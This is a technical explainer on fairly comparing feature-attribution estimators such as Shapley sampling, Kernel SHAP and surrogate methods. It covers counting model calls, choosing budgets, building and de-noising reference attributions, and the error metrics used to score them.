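# Judging feature-attribution estimates made with a limited number of model calls

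## What is estimated, and how model calls are counted

A feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. These parts, called features, can be columns of a table, patches of an image, single words, or whole passages that a search system has placed in a prompt. People use attributions to explain a prediction, credit an answer to its source, prune text that a model does not need, and sometimes catch a document planted to mislead the model. Computing the exact numbers requires running the model repeatedly with different features missing, which can take thousands or millions of runs. In practice, researchers estimate the numbers from far fewer runs and judge each estimator by how closely it matches a reference that took much more computation, whether in the values, their order, or the few largest. This comparison is of little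 use unless all the estimators estimate the same numbers and use the same amount of computation.

### Twelve passages and one answer

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built a prompt from twelve short passages on topics such as an exhibition of ancient coins, a fishing trip and a winter soup. The seventh passage describes a ceramic coating that turns blue when hot, and the prompt ends by asking for that colour. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, answered correctly. The researchers then held this answer fixed and measured how its probability changed when they suppressed different passages.

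Their measurement is an example of a value function, v(S), which takes a set S of features to keep, masks or removes the others, runs the model and returns a single number. Here the number is the log-probability of the answer, summed over its tokens (the word pieces the model produces one at a time). Each evaluation of the value function is one model call.

Other papers measure different model outputs and remove features in different ways. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces each missing word with a mask token and records the model's raw score for the predicted class or, for generated text, the perplexity of the original answer (a measure of how unlikely the answer is under the model). For tabular data, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes the common practice of replacing a missing feature with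 a baseline value. These choices change the exact attribution, so an evaluator has to fix one value function before making comparisons.

The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out value, the change in output when a single feature is removed from the full input. Computing it for all twelve passages takes thirteen calls, one with each passage removed and one on the intact prompt as the baseline. Liaw and colleagues found the largest drop for passage seven, as expected.

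Leave-one-out values are known to miss the importance of features that supply the same information. Suppose passage three also stated the colour, and the value function were 1 when at least one of the two passages stating it was present and 0 otherwise. Removing either passage alone would not change the value, so both would get a leave-one-out value of 0, although the answer depends entirely on them.

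The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by looking at smaller subsets as well. For feature i among a set N of n features it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k,\; i\notin S}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i to the subset S. The formula averages these contributions over all subsets of k other features, then averages the results over the n possible sizes k, from 0 to n − 1. In the invented example, passages three and seven each get 1/2, and the other ten get 0. The values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output on the full input and on the empty one.

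The calculation requires one model call for each subset. Twelve passages have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, fourteen features have 16,384, and each additional feature doubles the number. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) used 262,144 calls for each test example in a medical data set with only 18 features.

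### How estimators manage with fewer calls

The most direct approach randomly samples marginal contributions for each feature and averages them. Permutation sampling, a popular version, adds features to an empty input one at a time in random order and credits each feature with the resulting change in output.

The Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from the features present in S. Kernel SHAP, probably the best-known estimator, solves this regression on a sample of subsets instead of all of them. Musco and Witter's variant, Leverage SHAP, changes the sampling probabilities, and they prove an accuracy guarantee for it with a number of calls that grows roughly as n log n.

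A third family fits a more flexible model, called a surrogate, to the sampled outputs and computes the attribution from the surrogate without further calls to the original model. ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, as its surrogate. Regression MSR, the method of *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), adds a sampling-based correction for the surrogate's errors.

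Most estimators use a sampling scheme fixed in advance. A Gaussian process, a surrogate that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, lets an estimator choose the next subset based on earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for value functions that take a great deal of computation to evaluate, for example because each call retrains a model. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster successor.

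### What counts as one call

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, give a definition that an evaluator can adopt as it stands. The budget T is the number of times an estimator may access the value function, repeats included. Their reason is that running the model is usually the bottleneck, while the estimator's own arithmetic costs next to nothing. (It does not always cost next to nothing, as ShaplEIG shows below.)

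The budget is counted in model calls rather than marginal contributions, which matters because estimators differ in how many calls they need per contribution. An estimator that draws every contribution separately needs two calls for each one, v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}). Permutation sampling adds features one at a time and reuses each output as the starting point for the next feature, so n calls yield n contributions if the output on the empty input is already known. Kolpaczki and colleagues propose a scheme in between, which draws one random subset and then switches each feature in or out of it in turn, giving n contributions for n + 1 calls. The following example compares these counts for twelve features and a hypothetical budget of 120 calls.

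| Scheme | Calls for one contribution per feature | Contributions per feature from 120 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Each contribution drawn separately | 24 | 5 |
| Permutation sampling, empty input known | 12 | 10 |
| One shared subset per round | 13 | 9, with 3 calls left over |

The expected squared error of these estimators is inversely proportional to the number of contributions per feature, so the separate draws have twice the error of permutation sampling at the same T. An evaluator who compared them at the same number of contributions per feature would see no difference.

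Calls on the empty and full inputs are easy to leave out of the count. Kolpaczki and colleagues define the value of the empty input as zero, but a language model still gives an answer some probability when every passage is removed, and measuring that probability takes a call. Kernel SHAP needs the values of both inputs because it forces its estimates to add up to the difference between them. Its sampled subsets include neither input, so counting only those subsets misses two calls. An estimator can also save calls by storing these two values. Each later permutation of twelve features then takes eleven calls, so 1,200 calls allow 108 permutations instead of 100. The gain is small, but the same storage rule should apply to every estimator in the comparison.

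Many recent estimators evaluate each subset of features together with its complement, the features it leaves out. Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two values in each pair, so the surrogate in ShapleyOG trains on one number per pair and gets T/2 observations from T calls. Someone who took "observations" or "samples" in a paper to mean calls could give a paired method twice as many calls as the methods it is compared with.

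Start-up calls should count towards the budget too. ShapleyOG begins by evaluating the empty input, the full input, each feature alone, and the input with each feature removed in turn. This takes 2n + 2 calls: 26 for the twelve passages and 224 for an input with 111 features, the largest in its main experiment. Rundel and colleagues count these calls towards ShapleyOG's budget. The same calls also provide everything needed for an exact leave-one-out attribution. Two of the algorithms that Kolpaczki and colleagues test have a warm-up phase of 30 rounds, with n + 1 calls per round. With 14 features, the warm-up takes 450 calls, so if it were left out of the count, a nominal budget of 500 calls would actually be 950.

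Backward passes are harder to count because each takes more computation than a plain run. A backward pass goes through the network in reverse to get the gradient, which is the sensitivity of the output to every feature at once. Liaw and colleagues estimate leave-one-out values from "sketches", which send random directions through the gradient computation and also collect higher derivatives. They count a sketch as one call. This suits their main result, that the number of calls needed for a fixed accuracy need not grow with n, provided that the effect of masking satisfies a smoothness condition they call stability. It is less suitable for comparing speed with plain masking. Their experiment uses eight sketches per trial and one exact evaluation for passage seven, which looks like less work than twelve removals, but Liaw and colleagues say that brute force may be faster at this size.

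Ancona and colleagues faced the same difficulty with DASP, an estimator that passes means and variances through a network instead of ordinary activations. They judged that this takes about twice as many operations as a normal run, so they doubled DASP's call count in all their results. An evaluator can adjust the count for a gradient method in the same way, by timing one of its passes and one plain call on the same machine and multiplying the number of passes by the ratio of the two times.

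A single value of v may require several runs of the model. Musco and Witter note that some applications define v(S) as an average over random baseline inputs and estimate that average from a finite sample. If the sample contained 50 baselines, for example, each call to v would take 50 model runs. The comparison is still fair if every estimator uses the same number of baselines, but the total number of model runs would be 50 times T.

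### Which budgets to compare at

Some authors scale the budget with the number of features, n. Musco and Witter use 5n sampled subsets to plot estimated against true values on eight data sets, which would be 60 for the twelve passages. Butler and colleagues use α · n · log2(n), with α set to 2, 4, 6 and 8, because their inputs vary in length by more than a hundred tokens and they want the task to be about equally hard for each. They borrow the scaling from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from few measurements. If the number of features and combinations that matter grows in proportion to n, and the number of candidates grows as a power of n, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as n log n. They call this a heuristic because the theorems of compressed sensing do not strictly apply. At α = 2, the formula gives 86 calls for twelve features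 and 4,096 for a review of 256 words; at α = 8, it gives 344 and 16,384.

Fixed budgets are simpler and better reflect how many calls a user can make. The ShapleyOG experiments record estimates at powers of two up to 8,192 calls, regardless of the number of features. However, the same budget creates very different conditions depending on the number of features. With 111 features, 8,192 calls is about 74 per feature, while with twelve features it is twice the number of possible subsets.

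Whichever rule sets the scale, a curve over several budgets is much more informative than a single point, because the ranking of estimators changes with the budget. Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with SPEX, an earlier method that also searches for interactions between features, and with LASSO, a sparse linear regression. SPEX is competitive with LASSO only at large values of α, so a comparison at α = 2 alone would have made it look useless. LASSO levels off while ProxySPEX keeps improving. DASP shows the opposite pattern to SPEX. It is accurate after few calls but is not guaranteed to reach the exact values, and plain sampling becomes more accurate with enough calls.

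Some estimators use different procedures at different budgets. OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), first fits boosted trees to its samples. If the budget is below a set multiple of the number of features, it returns the Shapley values of those trees. Otherwise, it uses the trees only to choose the terms of a regression and returns the regression's values. Testing OddSHAP at a single budget therefore evaluates only one of these procedures.

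A curve of error against number of calls also shows how many calls a method needs to reach a given error. On average over 14 test problems, ShapleyOG matches the error of OddSHAP, its strongest competitor, with up to about half as many calls. For users who pay per call, the number of calls needed is often more useful than the error at a fixed number of calls.

With small inputs, the budget can approach the total number of subsets. Musco and Witter point out that sampling with replacement stays inaccurate even when T reaches or exceeds 2^n, because it draws some subsets repeatedly. For example, twelve passages have 4,096 subsets, and if every subset were equally likely, 4,096 draws would reach about 63% of them on average. The widely used SHAP library therefore takes all subsets of a given size once the budget is large enough. An estimator is consistent if it returns the exact values, up to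 rounding error, when every subset has been evaluated. Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR are consistent, while *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* states that ProxySPEX is not.

Covering every subset can take far fewer than 2^n model calls. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a variant of the Shapley value in which all subsets in the same class share one output, so as many calls as there are classes are enough to recover the values to machine precision.

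A tiny error on a 12-feature input at T = 4,000 thus mostly reflects the large share of subsets evaluated, and it is a poor guide to performance on inputs with hundreds of features. Rundel and colleagues cap ShapleyOG's budgets at half of all subsets, which affects only their 13-feature problem. The 14-feature problems still reach exactly half at 8,192 calls, whereas the same budget covers less than 1% of the subsets of 20 features. Reporting T as a share of 2^n next to each small-input result requires no extra model calls and lets readers discount the result accordingly.

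### Equal calls and equal time

A good argument for counting calls, made by Ancona and colleagues, is that running time depends on how well each method is programmed, while the number of network evaluations does not. But the count leaves out the estimator's own computation, which can be very large for adaptive methods. ShaplEIG, for example, refits its Gaussian process and scores a large set of candidate subsets before each new call. On a crime data set with 101 features, this overhead came to 18 hours for a run of 2,048 calls. If each call took ten seconds, the calls themselves would take less than six hours. ShaplEIG does extremely well when methods are compared at equal numbers of calls, but a user with a fast model would have no reason to choose it.

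ShapleyOG cuts this overhead by choosing subsets in complementary pairs, fitting only the part of the value function that affects Shapley values, and refitting only when the number of calls reaches a power of two. On the crime data, it cut the 18 hours to under a minute. Across 15 test problems, with budgets up to 2,048 calls, Rundel and colleagues measured reductions by factors of 233 to 1,634. ShapleyOG's error ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times ShaplEIG's, with a geometric mean of 1.03, so it was about as accurate on average but less accurate on some problems.

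They then compared ShapleyOG with non-adaptive estimators at equal total time, which is the overhead plus the number of calls times an assumed time per call. At 0.01 seconds per call, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more per call, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total time. For the larger problems, ShapleyOG's overhead is about a minute at 2,048 calls, while the calls themselves take 20 seconds at 0.01 seconds each and nearly three and a half minutes at 0.1 seconds each.

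The authors measured the overhead on their own hardware, and they claim the advantage at 0.1 seconds per call only where a budget of a few thousand calls is enough. The overhead grows faster than the budget. At 8,192 calls on the larger problems, it takes about 15 minutes, slightly more than the calls themselves take at 0.1 seconds each. They say it is an open question whether the lead in accuracy persists at very large budgets. Non-adaptive estimators did better on a few small problems, especially with many calls, and the authors do not know which properties of those problems explain this.

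The time per call in such a sum also has to be the effective time. Suppose a single masked prompt takes 0.1 seconds, but a graphics processor handles a batch of 32 in 0.32 seconds. An estimator that fixes its subsets in advance can submit them in batches, so each call effectively takes 0.01 seconds, the rate at which OddSHAP came out ahead. An evaluator comparing estimators at equal time should therefore time the calls as each estimator would make them, and report the number of calls and the overhead separately so that a reader with a slower or faster model can recalculate the total.

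## Building the costly reference and measuring its own error

After fixing the budgets, an evaluator needs a reference to score the estimates against. The reference may take thousands of times as many model calls as an estimate, but the evaluator only has to compute it once per test example and can reuse it for every estimator and budget.

### What each kind of reference costs

At 0.1 seconds per call, enumerating every subset takes about seven minutes for 12 passages and 29 hours for 20 features. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. They enumerated every subset of their 18-feature medical data for 100 test examples, which took about 26 million calls. That many calls is feasible for a network with 18 numeric inputs, but hardly for a language model.

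An evaluator who has enumerated the subsets can save the outputs in a table for the estimators to use. Rundel and colleagues did this for most of the problems in their ShaplEIG experiments. Sharing the table also guarantees that the reference and the estimates use the same value function. If v(S) is an average over randomly drawn baselines, however, the table is exact only for those draws. An estimator that draws its own baselines will produce values that differ from the reference even after evaluating every subset.

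Tree models allow exact references for many more features, because an algorithm can work through the splits of each tree without enumerating subsets. Rundel and colleagues used one such algorithm, Linear TreeSHAP, for random forests with 60, 79 and 101 features. Enumerating the subsets of 101 features would take about 2.5 × 10^30 calls. However, these references exist only for trees. Several recent estimators use boosted trees as surrogates, which may fit a forest more easily than they would fit a neural network.

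A leave-one-out reference needs by far the fewest model calls, n + 1 for n features, or 785 for an image of 784 pixels. It is suitable for judging estimators of leave-one-out values, such as the sketches of Liaw and colleagues, but not Shapley estimators. Ancona and colleagues prove that leave-one-out and Shapley values are equal when the model is linear and missing features are set to zero. This case is a useful test of the software, because every estimator should return each feature's weight times its value.

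For longer inputs to a neural network, the usual reference is a very long sampling run. Ancona and colleagues ran about 800,000 iterations of Shapley sampling on each of 50 DNA sequences of 200 letters. For 50 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, they report 6 million evaluations and about four hours of computing. If the 6 million evaluations cover all 50 images, each image had 120,000, enough for roughly 153 marginal contributions per pixel.

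The reference's error depends on how long the sampler ran, even if the sampler is unbiased. An unbiased sampler is right on average over many runs, but the reference is a single run, so unbiasedness is not quite enough to call it faithful.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) built a stopping rule into their software package, *shapr*. The package estimates the standard deviation of each Shapley value by resampling the subsets it has already evaluated. For each test example, it divides the largest of these standard deviations by the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. Sampling stops when the median of this ratio across test examples falls below a threshold. They mention 0.01 as a threshold.

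The rule suits explanations, but an evaluator may want a stricter one for a reference. Because it uses the median, almost half of the test examples can still be noisier than the threshold. Noise of 1% of the range can also be large relative to a small attribution. If the values ran from 0 to 2, the rule would accept a standard deviation of 0.02, so two features with exact values of 0.01 and 0.03 could easily swap places in the ranking. Requiring every test example to pass, with a lower threshold if the full order matters, would remove most of this risk.

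### Using the same value function throughout

The reference and the estimates must use the same masking rule, baseline and output scale. Otherwise, the measured error includes the difference between the exact attributions for the two setups, which more model calls cannot remove.

The masking rule causes the most trouble with tabular data. Jullum and colleagues distinguish two value functions:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid x_S = x_S^*\right], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{\bar S},\, x_S^*)\right]$$

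Here x* is the test example and S̄ is the set of missing features. The conditional version fills in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, while the marginal version draws them from the data as a whole. According to Jullum and colleagues, the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning defined v as the conditional version but estimated the marginal one, and almost all software still does the same.

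Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly. In an invented example, suppose a model returns feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the test example. The marginal Shapley values are 1 and 0. The conditional values are 0.6 and 0.4, because knowing feature 2 alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. A perfect estimate of either pair of values would therefore have an MSE of 0.16 if scored against the other pair.

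An exact algorithm can still have this problem, because it is exact only for its own value function. The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, but Jullum and colleagues say it is often severely biased in practice. Its output would be a poor reference for an estimator that approximates the conditional distribution better.

For language models, the size of the attributions also depends on how the output is scaled. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, whereas Liaw and colleagues sum them. For a ten-token answer, summing would make every attribution 10 times as large and the MSE 100 times as large, without changing the order of the features.

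Switching from log-probabilities to probabilities can change the order too. Suppose that an answer has a probability of 2% with only passage A present and 1% with only passage B, and that adding passage C raises these to 50% and 80%. With three passages in all, A's Shapley value minus B's is

$$\phi_A-\phi_B = \tfrac12\left[v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\{A,C\})-v(\{B,C\})\right]$$

This comes to 0.11 on the log scale, so A ranks above B, but −0.145 with plain probabilities, so B ranks above A. Leave-one-out values would keep the same order on both scales, because taking logarithms does not change which single removal lowers the output most.

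Pan and colleagues' experiment has this kind of mismatch. Their method, CAMAB, and their version of SHAP both use log-probabilities, while the official code for ContextCite, a competitor based on sparse linear regression, uses logits (log-odds). Part of CAMAB's lead over ContextCite could therefore come from the difference in output scale, which does not affect its lead over SHAP.

Notation can also cause errors. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces S as the set of masked words, whereas the later *ProxySPEX* uses S for the words that remain. Combining code from both without noticing this difference would flip the sign of every Shapley value.

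A quick check is to see whether the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). This catches a wrong scale or sign, but not the mismatch in the two-feature example, where both attributions add up to 1. A safer check is to take an input with about eight features and give each consistent estimator every subset (256 for eight features). Any difference from the reference beyond rounding error then comes from a mismatch or a bug.

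### Noise in a sampled reference

Even with matching value functions, a sampled reference has an error of its own. Suppose that the estimate of a feature is its exact value plus an error e, and the reference is the exact value plus an error u, and that both errors are zero on average. The expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e-u)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(e) + \operatorname{Var}(u) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(e,u)$$

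Suppose a sampler's error variance is c/T, where T is the number of model calls and c is a constant. The variance is c/1,000 for an estimate from 1,000 calls and c/10,000 for an independent reference from 10,000 calls. The covariance is zero, so the variances add and the measured MSE is 1.1 × c/1,000, which is 10% too high.

Suppose the evaluator saves calls by including the estimate's 1,000 samples in the reference's 10,000. The estimate then makes up one tenth of the reference, and the covariance between the two is c/10,000. The measured MSE falls to 0.9 × c/1,000, which is 10% too low. If only one estimator's samples went into the reference, its measured MSE would be 18% lower than that of an equally accurate competitor. The reference therefore needs its own random seeds.

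An independent reference adds the same amount to every estimator's expected MSE. This does not change how the estimators rank on average, but it makes the better ones' advantage look smaller. In the constructed case, an estimator with a tenth of the sampler's error would have a measured MSE of 0.2 × c/1,000 against the sampler's 1.1 × c/1,000, so a tenfold advantage would look 5.5-fold.

To measure the noise, the evaluator can compute two independent references and take the mean squared difference between them. Its expected value is twice the error variance of either reference, so the evaluator can correct each estimator's MSE by subtracting half of the measured difference. In the constructed case, the expected squared difference would be 0.2 × c/1,000, and subtracting half of this from 1.1 × c/1,000 gives the correct c/1,000.

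With plain sampling, the check needs no extra calls. The evaluator splits a run of 20,000 calls into two halves, compares the estimates from each half, and uses their average as the reference. The average has half the error variance of either estimate, so the amount to subtract becomes a quarter of the squared difference between the two estimates.

The evaluator should also compute the rank correlation and top-k recall between the two references. If they share eight of their ten most important features, such a reference may not reliably measure recall much above 0.8.

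Two references from the same method can agree closely and both be wrong, because comparing them detects random noise but not bias. A reference from a boosted-tree surrogate, for example, could repeat the same error in every run, and estimators with similar surrogates would look more accurate because they share that error. An unbiased sampler is a safer choice for the reference, even if it needs more calls.

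### How reference noise limits correlation

Noise in the reference limits correlations by adding variation that no estimate can predict, so even the exact attribution cannot reach a correlation of 1. Its expected Pearson correlation, which is computed from values rather than ranks, is at most the square root of the reference's reliability. Reliability is the share of the reference's variance across features that comes from the exact values. A hypothetical reliability of 0.8 would give a ceiling of √0.8, or about 0.89.

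Reliability equals the expected correlation between two independent references, so it can be estimated by computing two and correlating them. In this example, they would correlate at about 0.8, and an exact attribution would correlate with either at about 0.89, which is the ceiling. Dividing a measured correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without the reference's noise, so 0.85 would become about 0.95. The division is valid for Pearson correlations when the estimate's errors are independent of the reference's, but is only an approximation for Spearman correlations.

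*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) studies this effect in detail for attributions to training examples instead of input features. The standard score for such attributions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its output on a test example. They also predict each output by summing the attributions of the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples.

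Retraining on the same subset gives a different output each time, since the order of the data and often the initial weights are random. Researchers therefore average the outputs of R retrainings per subset. Vary and colleagues write the Pearson version of the remaining effect as

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where ρ is the correlation without retraining noise, and λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the expected outputs across subsets. A reliability of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25 and R = 1.

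To measure λ, they retrained three models thousands of times: a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT on a question-answering task called QNLI, and GPT-2 on the text collection WikiText-2. The last three columns below show the formula's results for their median values of λ.

| Task | Subsets × retrainings | Median λ | Share of ρ left, R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
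| CIFAR-10 | 300 × 40 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 400 × 20 | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| WikiText-2 | 400 × 20 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, with the usual five retrainings per subset, even a perfect attribution would look mediocre, with a correlation of about 0.77. Differences between tasks could also come more from retraining noise than from the attribution method.

Vary and colleagues' correction estimates the noise from the variance among retrainings on the same subset, and removes it from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. This takes at least two retrainings per subset. To test the correction, they computed the reference scores from held-out retrainings, which avoids the problem of shared samples. On CIFAR-10, two retrainings with the correction left much less bias than 20 without it. A variant reproduced the usual five-retraining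 score with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings.

A second correction adjusts for the bias from using few subsets. Spearman correlations from a small sample are biased, usually towards zero, and averaging over many test examples does not reduce this bias because it is the same each time. With the correction, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 gave the same accuracy as 96 without it.

Vary and colleagues did not test either correction on input features. The first should also work for a sampled reference, with independent references replacing the retrainings. The second does not apply to a correlation across the features of one input, because those features are the whole set, not a sample from a larger one. Vary and colleagues also show how to predict the score an attribution method would reach if researchers averaged its estimates over more runs. That prediction does not suit a comparison at a fixed budget,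 because the evaluator wants the score to reflect the estimate's noise.

### Testing an attribution without a reference

Close agreement with a good reference shows that an estimator has computed the chosen attribution accurately, but the attribution may still describe the model poorly. To check this, an evaluator can use the attribution to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then compare the predictions with the outputs of new calls.

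Kang and colleagues call the result faithfulness and define it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S\left(\hat f(S)-f(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S\left(f(S)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

where f(S) is the output on a masked input, f̂(S) is the prediction and f̄ is the average output. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. In principle the sums cover all subsets, but Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random test masks per input. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 for ProxySPEX, which matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls.

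An exact attribution can do badly on this test. In the earlier invented example, two passages both state the colour, and each has an exact Shapley value of 1/2. Adding the values of the passages present predicts outputs of 0, 1/2 and 1 with neither, one and both present, but the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. R² over all subsets is 1/3. The exact leave-one-out values are both 0, so subtracting the values of any removed passages from the full output predicts 1 for every subset, and R² is −1/3.

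Agreement with a reference cannot show how well an attribution predicts the model's behaviour. Both attributions would match their own references perfectly, yet the Shapley values predict the behaviour better, and neither predicts it well. But R² cannot replace a reference for judging an estimator, because a wrong estimate of 2/3 for each passage would raise R² to 0.56, which is higher than the R² of the exact Shapley values.

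The choice of test masks also affects R². Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of their comparison because the SPEX experiments found that its R² was negative. If all subsets are equally likely, about 95% of the test masks for a 256-word review keep between 112 and 144 words. Shapley values give equal weight to every subset size, including the many sizes that this sampling almost never produces. The negative R² may therefore reflect this difference, noise in the estimates, or both. SPEX and ProxySPEX also use combinations of words to predict outputs, so their higher scores partly reflect a richer description than one number per feature.

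Jullum and colleagues use another test, called MSE_v, for conditional value functions, which someone has to estimate from data before computing any Shapley values. It averages a squared error over subsets and test examples:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \operatorname*{mean}_{S,\,i}\left(f(x_i)-\hat v(S,x_i)\right)^2$$

Here v̂ is the estimated value function, and f(x_i) is the model's output on the complete test example. Comparing v̂ with f(x_i) works because the conditional expectation has the lowest mean squared error of any prediction of f(x_i) that uses only the features in S. On average, MSE_v equals the squared error of v̂ relative to the true value function, plus a constant that comes from the information missing in S and is the same for every method. The method with the lowest MSE_v is therefore closest to the true value function, at least when there are enough test examples.

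Jullum and colleagues give two limitations of MSE_v. The first is that the constant is unknown, so MSE_v can rank methods but cannot show how close any of them is to the truth. Suppose two methods score 4.1 and 4.2. If the constant is 4.0, the first has half the error of the second, but if it is 1.0, their errors are almost the same. The second limitation is that MSE_v measures errors in the value function, which can cancel in the Shapley formula. For example, a v̂ that is too high by the same amount for every subset gives exactly the right Shapley values. This may not matter much in practice, since a simulation study they cite found a roughly linear relationship between MSE_v and the error in the Shapley values.

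If the evaluator computed the reference from a poor estimate of the conditional distribution, an estimator could match the reference perfectly and still be far from the true conditional Shapley values. MSE_v helps with this problem, which agreement with the reference cannot address. However, MSE_v is unsuitable for marginal value functions, because it would penalise a perfect estimate of one.

LDS works for input features too, with masking in place of retraining. The evaluator masks random subsets of the input, sums the attributions of the remaining features, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the observed outputs. Because LDS uses ranks, a constant shift or a change of scale in the predictions doesn't affect it, so the method that scores best on LDS may not score best on R². If repeated calls return the same output, there is no equivalent of retraining noise to correct.

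All of these tests require model calls. The 10,000 test masks in the SPEX experiments require as many as the constructed sampling reference above. Every method can share these masks, but only if no method has used them for fitting. Otherwise, the score would reward a surrogate for memorising outputs from its fitting data.

### Comparing attributions with human labels

HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators have marked the sentences that contain those facts, and Pan and colleagues used these labels to test their method, CAMAB. It keeps a running estimate of each sentence's contribution, with its uncertainty. Before each call, it randomly draws a plausible contribution for each sentence from this estimate and keeps only the sentences whose draw is positive. It therefore concentrates on sentences that look useful while still trying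 some it is unsure about.

The evaluation of CAMAB used 200 questions with at most 40 sentences each, and allowed 40 calls per question to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. CAMAB ranked a labelled sentence first for 78% of the questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for a random ranking. An exact leave-one-out attribution for 40 sentences takes 41 calls, so it would be a natural baseline at this budget.

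The result is encouraging for someone who wants to find the evidence behind an answer. Labels can reveal that an accurate attribution is useless for this purpose, for example because the masking rule produces garbled prompts and the value function mostly measures the effect of the garbling. A reference computed with the same masking rule would have the same fault, so agreement with it would not reveal the problem.

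But the labels mark the sentences that a person needs to answer the question, and the model may not have used them. A language model may be able to answer from its training data alone. An exact attribution would then give the labelled sentences values near zero and score badly. The model may also rely on an unlabelled sentence that happens to mention the right name, and an estimator that correctly ranked this sentence first would be marked wrong.

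Ancona and colleagues also warn that judging explanations by human intuition is dangerous, because a network may have learned patterns that people do not expect. They relied on exact Shapley values where they could compute them. Each HotpotQA question has at most 40 sentences, so a long sampling run on a few dozen questions would be feasible. It would show whether CAMAB's advantage over SHAP comes from more accurate estimates or from a preference for the kind of sentence that annotators mark.

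## Measuring the error in the attribution values

The evaluator subtracts the reference from an estimate to get one error per feature, then combines the errors into a single score. Such scores matter most when someone will use the values themselves, for example to divide a payment among the sources of an answer.

### Four ways to combine the errors

Write φ̂ᵢ for the estimated attribution of feature i and φᵢ for its reference value. The two most common scores are

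$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2,\qquad \text{normalised error}=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}$$

Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error before averaging, so one error of 0.2 counts as much as four errors of 0.1. MSE is therefore a good choice when large errors do disproportionate harm. It can also be split into squared bias and variance, which helps explain why an estimator is inaccurate.

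The square root of the MSE is easier to interpret than the MSE because it has the same units as the model's output. If the output is a log-probability, an MSE of 0.0025 means a typical error of 0.05. With several test examples, it is best to average the MSEs before taking the root, since averaging the roots can rank the estimators differently.

Mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. It suits the payment example. Suppose twelve sources share one dollar in proportion to their attributions, and the estimates and the exact values are all nonnegative and each set adds up to 1. If the mean absolute error is 0.01, the absolute errors add up to 0.12. Half of that is overpayment, so 6 cents go to the wrong sources.

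Evaluators should use normalised error to compare results across tasks, because it does not depend on the output's units. Papers use several names for it, such as relative squared error. Some also use "MSE" for the sum of squared errors instead of the average, which makes the value ten times as large for an input with ten features. An evaluator should therefore check the definition before copying a number from another paper.

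### Bias and variance

A randomised estimator gives a different answer in each run. For any one feature, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]-\phi_i\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)$$

The first term is the squared bias, which is the squared error that would remain after averaging the estimates from infinitely many runs at the same budget. The second is the variance between runs. Averaging each term over the features splits the MSE into the same two parts.

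More model calls reduce the variance but may not reduce the bias. In a constructed example with T model calls, an unbiased estimator has a variance of 1/T, while a biased one has a variance of 0.2/T and a squared bias of 0.001. With 200 calls, the biased estimator has the lower expected MSE, 0.002 against 0.005. With 800 calls, both have an expected MSE of 0.00125. With 8,000 calls, the biased estimator's expected MSE is about eight times as high as the unbiased one's, and further calls would hardly reduce it.

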